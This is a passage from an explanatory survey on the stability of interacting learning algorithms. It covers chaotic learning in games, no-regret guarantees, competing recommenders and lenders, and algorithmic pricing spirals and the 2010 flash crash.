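When two learners have one parameter each, their joint path lies in a plane. If the steps are infinitely small, the path cannot cross itself, which rules out chaos. This argument does not apply to rock-paper-scissors, where each player chooses three frequencies that add up to 1, so the two players have four free numbers between them.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied rock-paper-scissors between two players who learn by reinforcement, playing a move more often the better it pays. They found Hamiltonian chaos when one player's gain was always the other's loss. In this kind of chaos, the path can be simple or chaotic depending on where the players start. Sato and colleagues also changed the game so that a tie pays one player a small amount. According to *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via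 Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023), some paths are chaotic whenever that amount is not zero, while in the classic game the players cycle around the equilibrium, where each plays every move a third of the time.

This chaos occurs even with infinitely small steps, so lowering the learning rate does not eliminate it. In Piliouras and Yu's model, by contrast, chaos appears only when the learners' total influence makes them overshoot.

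Learning can also become chaotic when each player has only two moves. *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (2021) gives a three-player example in which learning approaches a chaotic set of states. According to *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017), two players are enough, but only if learning proceeds in steps of finite size.

The players in Sato's model remember every round equally well. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, studied players whose memories fade. The conserved quantity generally disappears, but the players do not necessarily settle. They may fall into a lasting cycle, alternate between calm and turbulent periods, or show chaos that does not depend on a conserved quantity.

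*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reports that people cycle too. When volunteers were matched at random over repeated rounds, there were persistent cycles in how often the group as a whole played each move. A simple model of how players respond to their last result reproduced the cycles, while the equilibrium theory, in which everyone picks at random, did not. This is evidence of cycling among human learners, but not of chaos.

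### How often learning fails in random games

Three groups of researchers tested whether rock-paper-scissors is a special case by drawing the payoffs of games at random, keeping them fixed, and letting simulated players learn.

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, used two players with 50 moves each and a rule called experience-weighted attraction. A player keeps a score Qᵢ for every move i and updates it each round:

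Qᵢ′ = (1 − α)Qᵢ + the average payoff of move i against the opponent's current mix of moves.

The player then chooses move i with a probability proportional to e^(βQᵢ). The number α is the rate of forgetting. With α = 0.01, a payoff from 100 rounds ago has 37% of its original weight, and with α = 0.1 it has almost none. The number β determines how strongly a player favours moves with higher scores. The number Γ is the correlation between the two players' payoffs. At −1, one player's gain is the other's loss, and at 0 the payoffs are unrelated.

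The players settled when Γ was near −1 and memory was short, but their play usually became chaotic when the payoffs were unrelated and memory was long. Galla and Farmer mapped the boundary between these outcomes but did not report how often each occurred overall. In the most complex runs, a move's probability could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² before the player started using it again.

Exactly opposed aims make settling easier, even though they also produce the purest rotation. Pure rotation neither shrinks nor amplifies an error, so a little damping is enough to make it spiral inwards. Forgetting supplies the damping by pulling every player back towards using all moves equally. A small penalty on extremes had the same effect on the sender and the filter. In Sanders and colleagues' calculation for very many moves and very small steps, two players with exactly opposed payoffs settle with any amount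 of forgetting. When payoffs are only partly opposed, some errors also amplify themselves, and the damping has to outweigh that growth.

Sanders and colleagues extended the experiment to more players. The payoff tables grow so fast that ten players with ten moves each would need a hundred billion random numbers, so the researchers simulated two, three, four and five players with 50, 12, 6 and 4 moves. They started each setting from 500 random points. Depending on the setting, the share of runs that settled ranged from all of them to none, and more players needed faster forgetting. For unrelated payoffs and very many moves, they derived the condition for settling as

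α/β > √(e(p − 1)),

where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. The last column applies this to β = 0.05, the value in their simulations.

| Players | α/β must exceed | Forgetting per round at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 8% |
| 3 | 2.33 | 12% |
| 5 | 3.30 | 16% |
| 10 | 4.95 | 25% |

With three or more players, exactly opposed payoffs no longer guarantee that a little forgetting is enough for the players to settle. When payoffs were positively correlated, players with long memory settled, but on one of many equilibria, depending on where they started. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so an observer of a real system might not be able to tell lasting chaos from a slow approach to equilibrium.

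*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2017) gives a way to count unstable games without simulating learning. Two players take turns, each switching to the best reply, the move with the highest payoff against the other's last move. Since the number of moves is finite, they end up either at a fixed point, where neither gains by switching, or in a cycle. With two moves each and unrelated payoffs, 2 of the 16 possible arrangements of best replies (12.5%) form a cycle. With 30 moves each, 84% of games contain at least one cycle. This includes 36% that have no fixed point and 48% in which the players may reach either a cycle or a fixed point. Competition makes cycles more common. Even with only 10 moves each, a payoff correlation of −0.7 leaves just 2.7% of games without a cycle.

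These figures are shares of games that contain cycles, not shares of learners that fail to settle. So Pangallo and colleagues ran six learning rules on 1,000 random games with 20 moves, from 100 starting points each. The rules included reinforcement learning, replying to the opponent's average past behaviour, and anticipating the opponent's next update. For every rule, the number of moves in cycles relative to the number of fixed points accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in how often learners failed to settle. The relationship was weaker for individual games. Some learners failed to settle in games without cycles, and others settled in games without fixed points by mixing several moves.

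The failure rates also depend on how the researchers set the learning rules. For experience-weighted attraction, Pangallo and colleagues set α/β to the equivalent of 0.18 on Sanders and colleagues' scale. The minimum in the table above for two players with unrelated payoffs is 1.65. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes small steps and very many moves, but it suggests that Pangallo and colleagues' learners had memories far too long for settling to be likely. Players that forgot faster would probably have settled more often in the same games.

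### What random games leave out

In a random game, even similar moves, such as prices of 10.00 and 10.01, have unrelated payoffs. Real losses usually change gradually with a model's parameters, so a learner can correct a small error with a small change.

Random games also leave out weak coupling. The payoff of each combination of moves is drawn separately, so when one player changes its move, the payoffs of all the others' moves change completely. Each player's influence doesn't shrink as others join. These games therefore can't represent a lender whose applicants barely notice its rivals, which is the case in which the theorems on joint retraining guarantee convergence.

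The games that economists study most are rare among random ones. Pangallo and colleagues point out that potential games, coordination games and several other well-known families contain no best-reply cycles, and that randomly drawn games with many moves almost never belong to these families unless the players' interests are aligned. They compare their method with Robert May's work in ecology, which showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a very long time, so they must differ from random ones in some way, and ecologists are still working out how. Markets and road networks may differ from random games too. Pangallo and colleagues regard this as an open question and do not claim that the shares they found in random games apply to real markets.

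The simulated players also know what every move would have earned, including those they did not play, and they never change their learning rule. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* says that real players would probably change theirs during the game. Galla and Farmer argue that this would help only against simple patterns. A careful observer could learn to predict a cycle or a chaotic path with few dimensions, and profit from it. If the chaotic path had many dimensions, no realistic amount of data would be enough to predict it, and they conjecture that some games cannot be learned with any learning rule.

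The random-game results give good reason not to assume that strongly interacting learners with long memories will settle by default, but they are a poor guide to how often real learners fail to settle, because that depends on structure that randomly drawn games lack.

### What no-regret learners can guarantee

Farina and Perdomo's result on no-regret learners holds without any assumption about that structure. A learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss the best fixed model would have had on the same data. A no-regret learner's regret per round goes to zero as T grows, whatever data it receives.

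Farina and Perdomo consider any number of such learners, each training only on its own data. Their mixture picks a past round uniformly at random and has all the learners deploy their models from that round. On the resulting data, switching to a single fixed model would lower any learner's average loss by at most the largest regret per round among the learners. This guarantee doesn't weaken as learners join or as their influence grows, whereas Narang and colleagues' condition for joint retraining becomes harder to meet.

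The proof compares a learner's average loss with that of any fixed model in two stages. The first considers only the samples the learner received, where the difference is at most its regret per round, by definition. The second accounts for the possibility that those samples don't represent the distributions they came from. The learner chose each model before it received that round's sample, so the sampling errors average to zero in expectation. Neither stage depends on why the data changed. A rival affects the learner only through its data, and the no-regret property holds for any sequence of data.

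The bound falls quickly for losses with enough curvature. If a learner uses gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps, its average regret over T rounds is at most a constant times (1 + ln T)/T. With a constant of 1, that is 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. For convex losses without that curvature, the bound falls only in proportion to 1/√T.

Not all common ways of retraining meet the theorem's condition on regret. In the earlier example, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is 1/2 or more, and 1 if it is lower. A learner that refits on only the newest data is wrong by 1 every round, so its average squared loss is 1. A constant prediction of 1/2 would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same data, so the learner's regret grows by 0.75 every round and the theorem does not apply. A learner that refits on all its past data deploys 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, and its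 regret per round does go to zero.

Constant learning rates can also violate the condition. Bielawski and colleagues note that drivers in their traffic model can have large regret because the drivers' steps never shrink, and that average travel times are longer than at equilibrium. Chaos in such models therefore doesn't contradict Farina and Perdomo's theorem.

### Stable averages of models that never settle

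Even when all the learners are no-regret learners, the models they deploy can cycle forever. If the sender and the filter keep x and y between −1 and 1 and shrink their steps in proportion to 1/√t, as the guarantee for convex losses requires, x and y still spiral outwards until they reach these limits. They then keep circling, although each turn takes longer than the last. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that, in general, no-regret learners in a game need not stabilise.

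The learners' average settings do converge. If the filter's average setting over all rounds had been 0.3, the sender could have gained an average of 0.3 a round by always choosing x = −1. If the sender's average had been 0.2, the filter could have gained 0.2 a round by always choosing y = 1. Neither opportunity can last, because both learners' regrets per round go to zero. Both averages therefore go to 0, as does the average of xy. In the long run, each learner does as well on average as it would have done at equilibrium, even though the deployed models never reach it. According to Bielawski and colleagues, the same holds for the chaotic rock-paper-scissors players when one player's gain is the other's loss.

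Farina and Perdomo write that common algorithms such as gradient descent are "naturally stabilizing" and prevent runaway feedback loops. This is true of the mixture but not always of the models in use, as the spam example shows. Whether the difference matters depends on what happens to the losses.

A guarantee about the average is useful when gains and losses accumulate and no single round can do lasting damage. An advertiser that overbids one week and underbids the next may care only about the yearly total. Such a guarantee is little help to a lender that one bad month can bankrupt. It is also little help to the people the models assess, because each decision comes from the model in use at the time. Two similar borrowers who apply a few months apart, at opposite ends of the lender's cycle, may get opposite decisions.

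Learners could try to stop the cycle by deploying the mixture itself, but they would all have to draw the same past round. Suppose each of two learners sees outcomes equal to the other's prediction, and both predicted 0 in half the past rounds and 1 in the other half. If they draw the same past round, their predictions are always right. If they draw independently, they disagree half the time and their average squared loss is 0.5, while a constant prediction of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.25. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee covers only the joint draw, which competitors would have to coordinate.

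Replacing the mixture with one averaged model doesn't guarantee stability either. In the example with a cutoff at 1/2, the learner that uses all its data eventually alternates between exactly 1/2 and slightly less, so the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1. No fixed model would do noticeably better on those outcomes. The average of the learner's models is slightly below 1/2, but if the learner deployed that average permanently, every outcome would be 1 and retraining would immediately change the model. Farina and Perdomo cite an earlier proof that a single learner's averaged model is stable, but the proof requires the condition εβ/γ < 1.

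A learner can also have low regret and still predict badly. Regret is measured against the best fixed model on the data that occurred, and when data swing widely, every fixed model may do badly. If outcomes alternate between 0 and 1 for reasons unrelated to the learner, a constant prediction of 1/2 has no regret, though a model that predicted the alternation would make no errors.

Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of deployments, as when listeners' tastes reflect years of recommendations. In that setting, they guarantee only that no fixed model would have done much better on the data that actually arrived. Deploying an old model again would not restore the tastes listeners had when they first responded to it, so in this case the learners have no stable mixture to rely on.

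## Competing services and recommenders that share users

Online services learn only from the people who use them, so users who switch services change the training data of both. When a listener leaves one music service for another, the first stops collecting her data and the second starts. Each service then retrains on its current users, and the new models give other users a reason to switch. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) analyses this form of coupling. It also cites earlier work showing that people who can choose between competing providers have no reason to go to the trouble of altering their records. Competition may therefore weaken the coupling in the lending example, where applicants closed credit cards to get a more favourable result from a model, but add coupling through users who switch.

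### Why services specialise

Dean and colleagues divide users into groups, each of which can be a section of the population, a single person or a type of task. The data that each group produces never change, but the group can change how it divides its time among the services. For example, if one language model is better at creative writing and another at homework questions, each may receive more and more of the prompts it already handles well.

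In each round, each group first shifts time towards the services that predict it better. In the main example, a group multiplies its share at each service by e^(−k × loss), where k sets how fast users react, and rescales the shares to add up to 1. Each service then retrains on its new mix of users, either by refitting completely or by taking a small gradient descent step on its loss.

Take two groups of equal size and two services that each choose one number, such as how loud their music should be. Group A prefers 0, group B prefers 10, and a user's loss is the squared distance between preference and service. If each service has half of each group, both services choose 5 and nobody has a reason to move. But suppose service 1 starts with 55% of group A and 45% of group B, and service 2 has the rest. With k = 0.02 and complete refitting, they develop as follows:

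| Round | Share of each group at the service closer to it | Service 1 | Service 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 24.8 |
| 1 | 60% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 69% | 3.1 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| 3 | 83% | 1.7 | 8.3 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1.0 |

The small initial imbalance roughly doubles in each of the first rounds. A single service whose users could not leave would stay at the equilibrium of 5. Coupling makes that equilibrium unstable, and the instability leaves users better off.

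The average loss falls because users and services both reduce the same sum, which adds up, over all groups and services, the group's size times its share at the service times its loss there. Users lower the sum by moving while the models are fixed, and services lower it by retraining while the users are fixed. The services can all retrain at once because each service's users make up a separate part of the sum. Dean and colleagues prove that the sum never rises under any rules with these two properties. Theocharis's firms also had a shared quantity that fell when they took turns.

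The same sum explains the split. Once the services have refitted, the average loss in the example is 100a(1 − a), where a is the share in the table's second column. This loss is highest at a = 1/2 and zero when each group uses only one service. With more groups and services, the loss after refitting is still a concave function of the shares, so its low points are where every group uses a single service. A group can remain spread over several services only if each is already ideal for it, and Dean and colleagues show that tiny changes in the losses destroy such arrangements.

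Two services can split the market in two ways, since either one can end up at 0. Conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium, such as those for joint retraining, therefore cannot hold here, but the services still settle.

Users and services settle because they take turns. Suppose instead that both act on last round's information. Service 1 is at 0 but has group B, and service 2 is at 10 but has group A. Each group switches to the other service, while each service refits to the group that is leaving it. Service 1 is now at 10 with group A, and service 2 is at 0 with group B. Everyone is at the wrong service again, and the cycle repeats forever with a loss of 100. The loop requires everyone to switch at once. Users who shift as gradually as those in the table would still sort themselves.

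### Groups that leave and groups that lose out

Some users can get bad results even when the total falls. Dean and colleagues contrast their findings with work on single services by Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) and Zhang and colleagues (2019). In that work, a service that minimises its average loss fits the majority best, so minority users leave. The service then has less data about them and serves them even worse.

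This can happen in the example if group A makes up 60% of users and there is only one service. The service chooses 4, which gives group A a loss of 16 and group B a loss of 36. If users who go without the service have a loss of 25, group B leaves. The service then moves to 0, where group B would have a loss of 100 if it came back. The average loss, counting those who left, still falls from 24 to 10. A second service that starts at 6 would attract group B, then retrain to 10 and bring everyone's loss to zero. A single service could also have kept group B by minimising the loss of its worst-served group, the kind of remedy the earlier work proposes.

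The result that several services do better depends on assumptions that matter in practice. Users must want accurate predictions, which is what services optimise, and must notice which service provides them. Their tastes must stay fixed, so recommendations cannot change what a group likes. Services must fit their models to the users they have, rather than choose models to capture a rival's users. Dean and colleagues also set aside the problem of small samples in their theorems, though a new service for a small group may have too little data to learn what that group wants.

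Even then, services can settle on a poor division of the market. Suppose three groups prefer 0, 2 and 10 and make up 45%, 45% and 10% of users. The best arrangement puts one service at 1 for the two large groups and the other at 10, with an average loss of 0.9. But if one service starts with only the first group and the other with the remaining two, they settle at 0 and about 3.5, with an average loss of 5.2. The middle group stays with the second service because 3.5 is closer to 2 than 0 is. Dean and colleagues show that the gap between such a stable outcome and the best one can be arbitrarily large. Finding the best division is a version of k-means clustering, the problem of grouping points around a few centres, which has no known efficient solution in general.

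Adding a service can also hurt some users. Suppose three equal-sized groups prefer 0, 5 and 10, and each group's loss is its squared distance from the service it uses. A single service chooses 5. When a second service joins, the two may settle at 2.5 and 10. The average loss drops from 16.7 to 4.2, but the middle group's loss rises from 0 to 6.25. In simulations with 50 groups, Dean and colleagues repeatedly split a random service in two and let the market settle. Total loss fell as services were added, but some groups did worse.

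They also ran the model on California census records, with three services that predicted commuting times for six racial groups. The groups ended up divided among the services. The records were real but the switching followed the model's rule, so the experiment shows that real groups differ enough to split under that rule, not that commuters choose services this way. Each group gets better predictions, but the services end up segregated by race, so whether such a split is welcome depends on the setting.

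### Applicants who want approval

Loan applicants care more about being approved than about accuracy. An applicant who will default gains exactly when the lender makes a mistake, so an applicant's move to a service that is better for them can raise the lenders' loss, and the argument about a shared sum fails. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) studies users of this kind, with small digital loans as the main example. Applicants cannot change their records, but each goes to the lender that rates them highest, or stays away if every lender would refuse them. Each lender learns only about the people who use it.

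In the simplest example, retraining never settles. Five applicants each have two features, income and credit history, and each feature is either +1 or −1. Two applicants are positive on both and will repay. The other three, at (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), will default. Each lender computes a score by adding a constant to a weighted sum of the features, and approves anyone whose score is above zero. When a lender retrains, it picks the smallest weights that fit its latest data with zero loss.

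Lender 1 starts by looking only at income and lender 2 only at history. The two good applicants get the same score from both lenders and split their business between them. The applicant at (1, −1) goes to lender 1, and the one at (−1, 1) goes to lender 2. Everyone in lender 1's data now has a good income, so only history separates those who repay from the one who defaults, and lender 1 switches to history. Likewise, everyone in lender 2's data has a good history, so lender 2 switches to income. The two bad applicants then swap lenders, the lenders switch back, and the cycle repeats every two rounds.

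This cycle occurs even without coupling. A single lender that starts with income attracts the applicant at (1, −1), switches to history, attracts the one at (−1, 1) and switches back. Adding a second lender changes who gets loans. With only one lender, each of these two applicants gets a loan every other round, whereas with two, each can get a loan every round from whichever lender is currently using the wrong feature.

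Shekhtman and Dean restore convergence by letting lenders remember. If A is the latest use of a lender and M its memory, the new memory is

M′ = (A + pM)/(1 + p).

With p = 0.5, the latest round gets two thirds of the weight and all earlier rounds together get one third, so the weight of old records shrinks but never reaches zero. After two rounds, lender 1 has seen both the applicant at (1, −1) and the one at (−1, 1), and no rule based on one feature fits its data. The smallest weights that do fit are 1 each for income and history, with a constant of −1. Only applicants who are positive on both features score above zero, so the lender also refuses the applicant at (−1, −1), about whom it has no data. Lender 2 reaches the same rule, and neither rule changes after that.

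In their general proof, Shekhtman and Dean assume that some classifier is right about everybody. A lender that minimises its loss on everything it remembers can then achieve zero loss, so it makes no mistakes about anyone it has seen before. Only an applicant's first visit to a lender can force a change. With n applicants and m lenders there are at most n × m first visits, so changes can occur in at most n × m rounds (ten in the example). After the last of these rounds, every lender is right about all its users, and the applicants who would default have left.

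This argument works only if lenders never delete old records. Once defaulters stop applying, a lender that deletes old records will eventually have data only on people who repay, and retraining may lead it to approve the defaulters again. The proof also requires each lender to keep its current model unless another would lower its loss. If some people who repay have the same features as some who default, no perfect classifier exists and the theorem does not apply.

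In experiments on records of real and forged banknotes, five simulated services retrained while the holders of the notes looked for a service that would accept them. Without memory, two services were still oscillating after ten rounds. The other three had stopped changing because no more forgeries reached them. Which services oscillated and which stopped depended on the random starting data. With memory, all five settled after four rounds. In a similar test on bank-account fraud, the services settled after seven rounds, but Shekhtman and Dean had first removed the cases that a linear classifier could not separate. Real fraud data do not meet the assumption their guarantee depends on.

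### Borrowers who all switch at once

In the example with groups at 0 and 10, a small change in a service moves only some of its users. Mortgage borrowers may react much more abruptly. *Game Dynamics in Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2025) models two lenders that each choose an interest rate and a minimum credit score. Every borrower takes the lowest rate for which they qualify.

Suppose both lenders charge 6%, and 1,000 borrowers who qualify at both split evenly between them. If one lender cuts its rate to 5.99%, it gets all 1,000, and a cut a hundred times smaller would have the same effect. The theorems on joint retraining require a finite sensitivity ε, but no finite ε is large enough when an arbitrarily small rate change makes half of these borrowers switch lenders. Changes to the credit threshold can have a more gradual effect. If the cheaper lender lowers its minimum score from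 700 to 699, it gains only the borrowers who score 699.

The paper proves that the lenders still converge to a stable outcome if both use exponential weights, a no-regret rule, and their starting points meet mild conditions. Under this rule, each lender assigns a probability to every offer it could make and raises the probabilities of the more profitable ones. There are several stable outcomes, and which one the lenders reach depends on their starting points. A version of the result holds when lenders can only estimate their profits, provided they observe enough borrowers each round.

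Working with probabilities makes the market's response less abrupt. A rate cut can move the whole market, but a small change in the probability of that cut changes the rival's expected profit only slightly. This does not guarantee convergence in every game, since players of rock-paper-scissors also adjust probabilities and still cycle, so the guarantee must also depend on the structure of this market. Sudden switching invalidates proofs that rely on smoothness, but it does not by itself make lenders unstable.

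### What one recommender does on its own

Claims about competing recommenders need a baseline with only one recommender. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) provides one, built from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. The simulated customers bought what the recommender suggested with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose for themselves. The recommender retrained every month on the resulting purchases for 24 months. The researchers repeated the simulation with seven recommendation methods.

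Diversity was measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when nearly all go to a few. Going from no adoption to full adoption lowered the average customer's coefficient by 11% to 35%, so individual customers spread their purchases more evenly over items. With most recommendation methods, however, purchases in the whole market became more concentrated. The method also determined whether customers' purchases became more alike. LightGCN more than doubled the average overlap between customers' purchases, because at full adoption it recommended only the 20 most popular items, while NeuMF reduced the overlap by a third.

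A follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added listening histories from the music site Last.fm and tracked changes over the 24 months. Individual diversity fell over time at every adoption rate. Users who relied more on recommendations started with more varied consumption, but theirs narrowed too. Market concentration rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

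Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the feedback loop, but it also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody follows a recommendation. In that case it must come from how the simulated users choose for themselves. When they do, 40% of their options are things they have often consumed before and another 40% are popular with everyone. An unknown part of the narrowing at higher adoption rates may have the same cause. The evidence that recommendations concentrate demand is stronger for the Amazon data, where the effect grew with adoption. With the SpectralCF method, the market's Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 at no adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. On Last.fm the differences were small.

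A single recommender in these simulations therefore moves towards a steady state without oscillating widely or diverging. At least in the Amazon data, a few items get most of the demand in that state.

### Two recommenders with users who can switch

Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke (2025), in *Decoupled Recommender Systems*, used simulations to test whether people with unusual tastes do better when they can leave a recommender. They compared a market with one mainstream film recommender to a market that also had one for Westerns. They took 600 users from a public set of film ratings and exaggerated the differences between them, so that a tenth liked Westerns much more than in the original data and the rest liked them much less. Users reconsidered their choice of recommender every 30 days.

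Fans of Westerns gained a lot from the second recommender, while mainstream users lost a little, probably because some tried the Western recommender and got films they disliked. Mainstream studios also lost, but part of their loss is an artefact of the simulation, which required users to pick a film every day. With only one recommender, fans of Westerns had to pick mainstream films they did not want, and the simulation counted those choices as a benefit to the studios.

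*Fairness for niche users and providers* (McKinnie, Canel and two colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement and used a larger set of 6,040 users, about 90 of whom preferred horror. A general recommender and a horror recommender both retrained every ten days on their users' choices. All users started with the general recommender and could switch from the third period on. A score for how well recommendations matched users' tastes rose from 0.25 to at least 0.50 for horror fans and barely changed for everyone else. Users had mostly stopped switching by the tenth period, and longer runs made little difference.

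The study also varied the services' memory of users who switch. The old recommender either kept or deleted a user's data, and the new one either received the data or started with none. Horror fans ended between 0.50 and 0.53 under all four rules. McKinnie and Canel note that they would need repeated runs and significance tests to tell whether such small differences are real. For these users, being able to leave mattered far more than what happened to their data. Memory made a larger difference to the lenders because applicants exploited what a lender had forgotten, whereas a horror fan gains nothing from a recommender's mistakes.

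In both studies, as in the work of Dean and colleagues, users sort themselves between services and poorly served groups gain. Neither study tests whether the services would specialise on their own, because the researchers assigned one recommender to the niche from the start. They also kept tastes fixed, so promoting a film could not make anyone like its genre more, and studios could not change what they produced. This excludes reinforcing loops like the one between the two music services, for which theory predicts divergence.

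The simulations also don't show whether competition would undo the concentration that a single recommender produces. Horror fans with their own recommender might watch more varied films, or they might all watch the same 20 popular horror films. McKinnie and Canel counted total clicks for each type of studio but left to later work how those clicks were distributed among individual studios. None of these studies observed real services exchanging users and retraining on data from those who stayed, so the case that competing recommenders stabilize is based on theory and simulated users.

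## Trading and pricing algorithms that react to one another

Markets provide records of real algorithms reacting to one another, which the studies of recommenders lack. Two loops can connect such algorithms. In the fast loop, each algorithm follows a fixed rule, and the prices or orders it produces become inputs to the other algorithms within hours or milliseconds. In the slow loop, the rules change because their owners retrain them, or the algorithms update themselves, on data that the other algorithms have shaped. Only the slow loop makes the algorithms coupled learners. One way to tell which loop was at work in a price spiral or collapse is to ask whether it would still have happened if every parameter had been frozen just beforehand. If so, the fast loop was enough to cause it.

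### A $23 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011, *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book on developmental biology, was out of print. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were offering new copies for well over a million dollars each. The biologist Michael Eisen followed their prices for more than a week and worked out the pricing rule each seller was using (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

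Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, and the prices doubled roughly every three days. Eisen once saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57. Multiplying that price by the same factor eight more times gives a figure within about $50 of the copy's peak, $23,698,655.93, reached on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If both sellers had left their rules running from there, bordeebook's price would have returned to its peak in 51 rounds, or about seven weeks.

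In the response matrix, each seller had no effect on itself and a positive effect on the other. If one seller's price had been frozen, the other would have changed its price once and stopped. The instability came entirely from the two cross-effects, whose product was above 1. Bordeebook's large markup made prices rise quickly, but any markup above 0.17% would have made them rise without limit. If each seller had priced at 0.9983 times the other's price, both prices would have fallen towards zero, halving about every 200 rounds.

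Both rules make some sense for a seller that expects the other's price to stay fixed. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to undercut bordeebook slightly. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to cover buying the book elsewhere.

Neither rule learned anything. The multipliers stayed the same for the whole week, so freezing the parameters would have changed nothing. Some learning might have helped, since a rule that took sales into account could have lowered a price at which nobody was buying. Even a fixed maximum price of $200 in bordeebook's rule would have stopped the spiral, with one copy at $200 and the other at $199.66.

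*Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a *Financial Times* report on sellers who used rules to stay, say, $1 below their rivals, and on more complex algorithms that analysed data to find the prices most likely to win a prominent position on the site. The more complex algorithms could become coupled learners if they kept refitting to data that their rivals' prices had changed.

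### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It starts with a mutual fund group that wanted to protect the shares it held against a fall in price. At 2:32 pm in New York, the group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

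A rule of this kind can feed on itself. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold a position for long. When they buy from the sell program and pass the contracts on to one another, trading volume rises, and the program sells more. Suppose that all other trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute and that each contract the program sells changes hands another h times within the minute. The program's sales in the next minute are then

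0.09 × (10,000 + (1 + h) × sales in this minute).

| Times each contract changes hands again, h | Gain per minute | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | settle at 989 |
| 4 | 0.45 | settle at 1,636 |
| 9 | 0.90 | settle at 9,000 |
| 11 | 1.08 | grow without limit |

In this simplified version, sales grow without limit only if each contract is resold more than ten times within the minute, but the loop speeds up the selling even well below that level. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. By the end, high-frequency traders were trading heavily with one another. In 14 seconds just before the market stopped, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their net holdings.

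Meanwhile, buy orders in the E-mini market fell to fewer than 1,050 contracts by 2:45:28, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction. Prices stabilised and then rose, and by 3:08 the E-mini was back near its earlier level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, however, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

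Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They identified the accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts net. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers were offering about 30,000 contracts more than long-term buyers wanted. A third group bought most of the excess, and could probably take on so much because its members were selling shares at the same time. Those sales would have spread the fall in the futures market to the stock market.

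Kirilenko and colleagues measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with prices. This relationship changed for the market makers during the crash, but it did not change significantly for the high-frequency traders while prices fell, as one would expect of programs that keep following the same rule in an unusual market. Shortly before the halt, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and prices fell further as they sold.

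The flash crash is thus good evidence of coupling, but not of retraining. One program's sales raised the volume that set its next sales, and other programs' orders moved the prices they all responded to. But the sell program's rule contained nothing to learn, and a five-second pause ended the fall without anyone changing a model. Some traders may have been adjusting their software's parameters during the day, which a statistical pattern cannot reveal, but the official account explains the crash equally well if none of them were.

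### How far the algorithms caused the crash

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, disputed the role of the sell program in a statement the day after the official report. It noted that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded on the day of the crash. The fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the last three and a half minutes before the market turned, when prices fell fastest. It did more than half of its selling while prices were rising.

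The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program calculated its target from the previous minute's volume, so its share of current trading dropped whenever volume surged. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume would be only 4.5% of the new. The selling during the recovery is stronger evidence. The program still had some 40,000 contracts to sell and was following the same rule when the market rose, so the rule alone cannot have caused the collapse. The collapse probably also required a market in which buyers were already scarce, and the official report mentions unusually high volatility and thinning liquidity before the program started.

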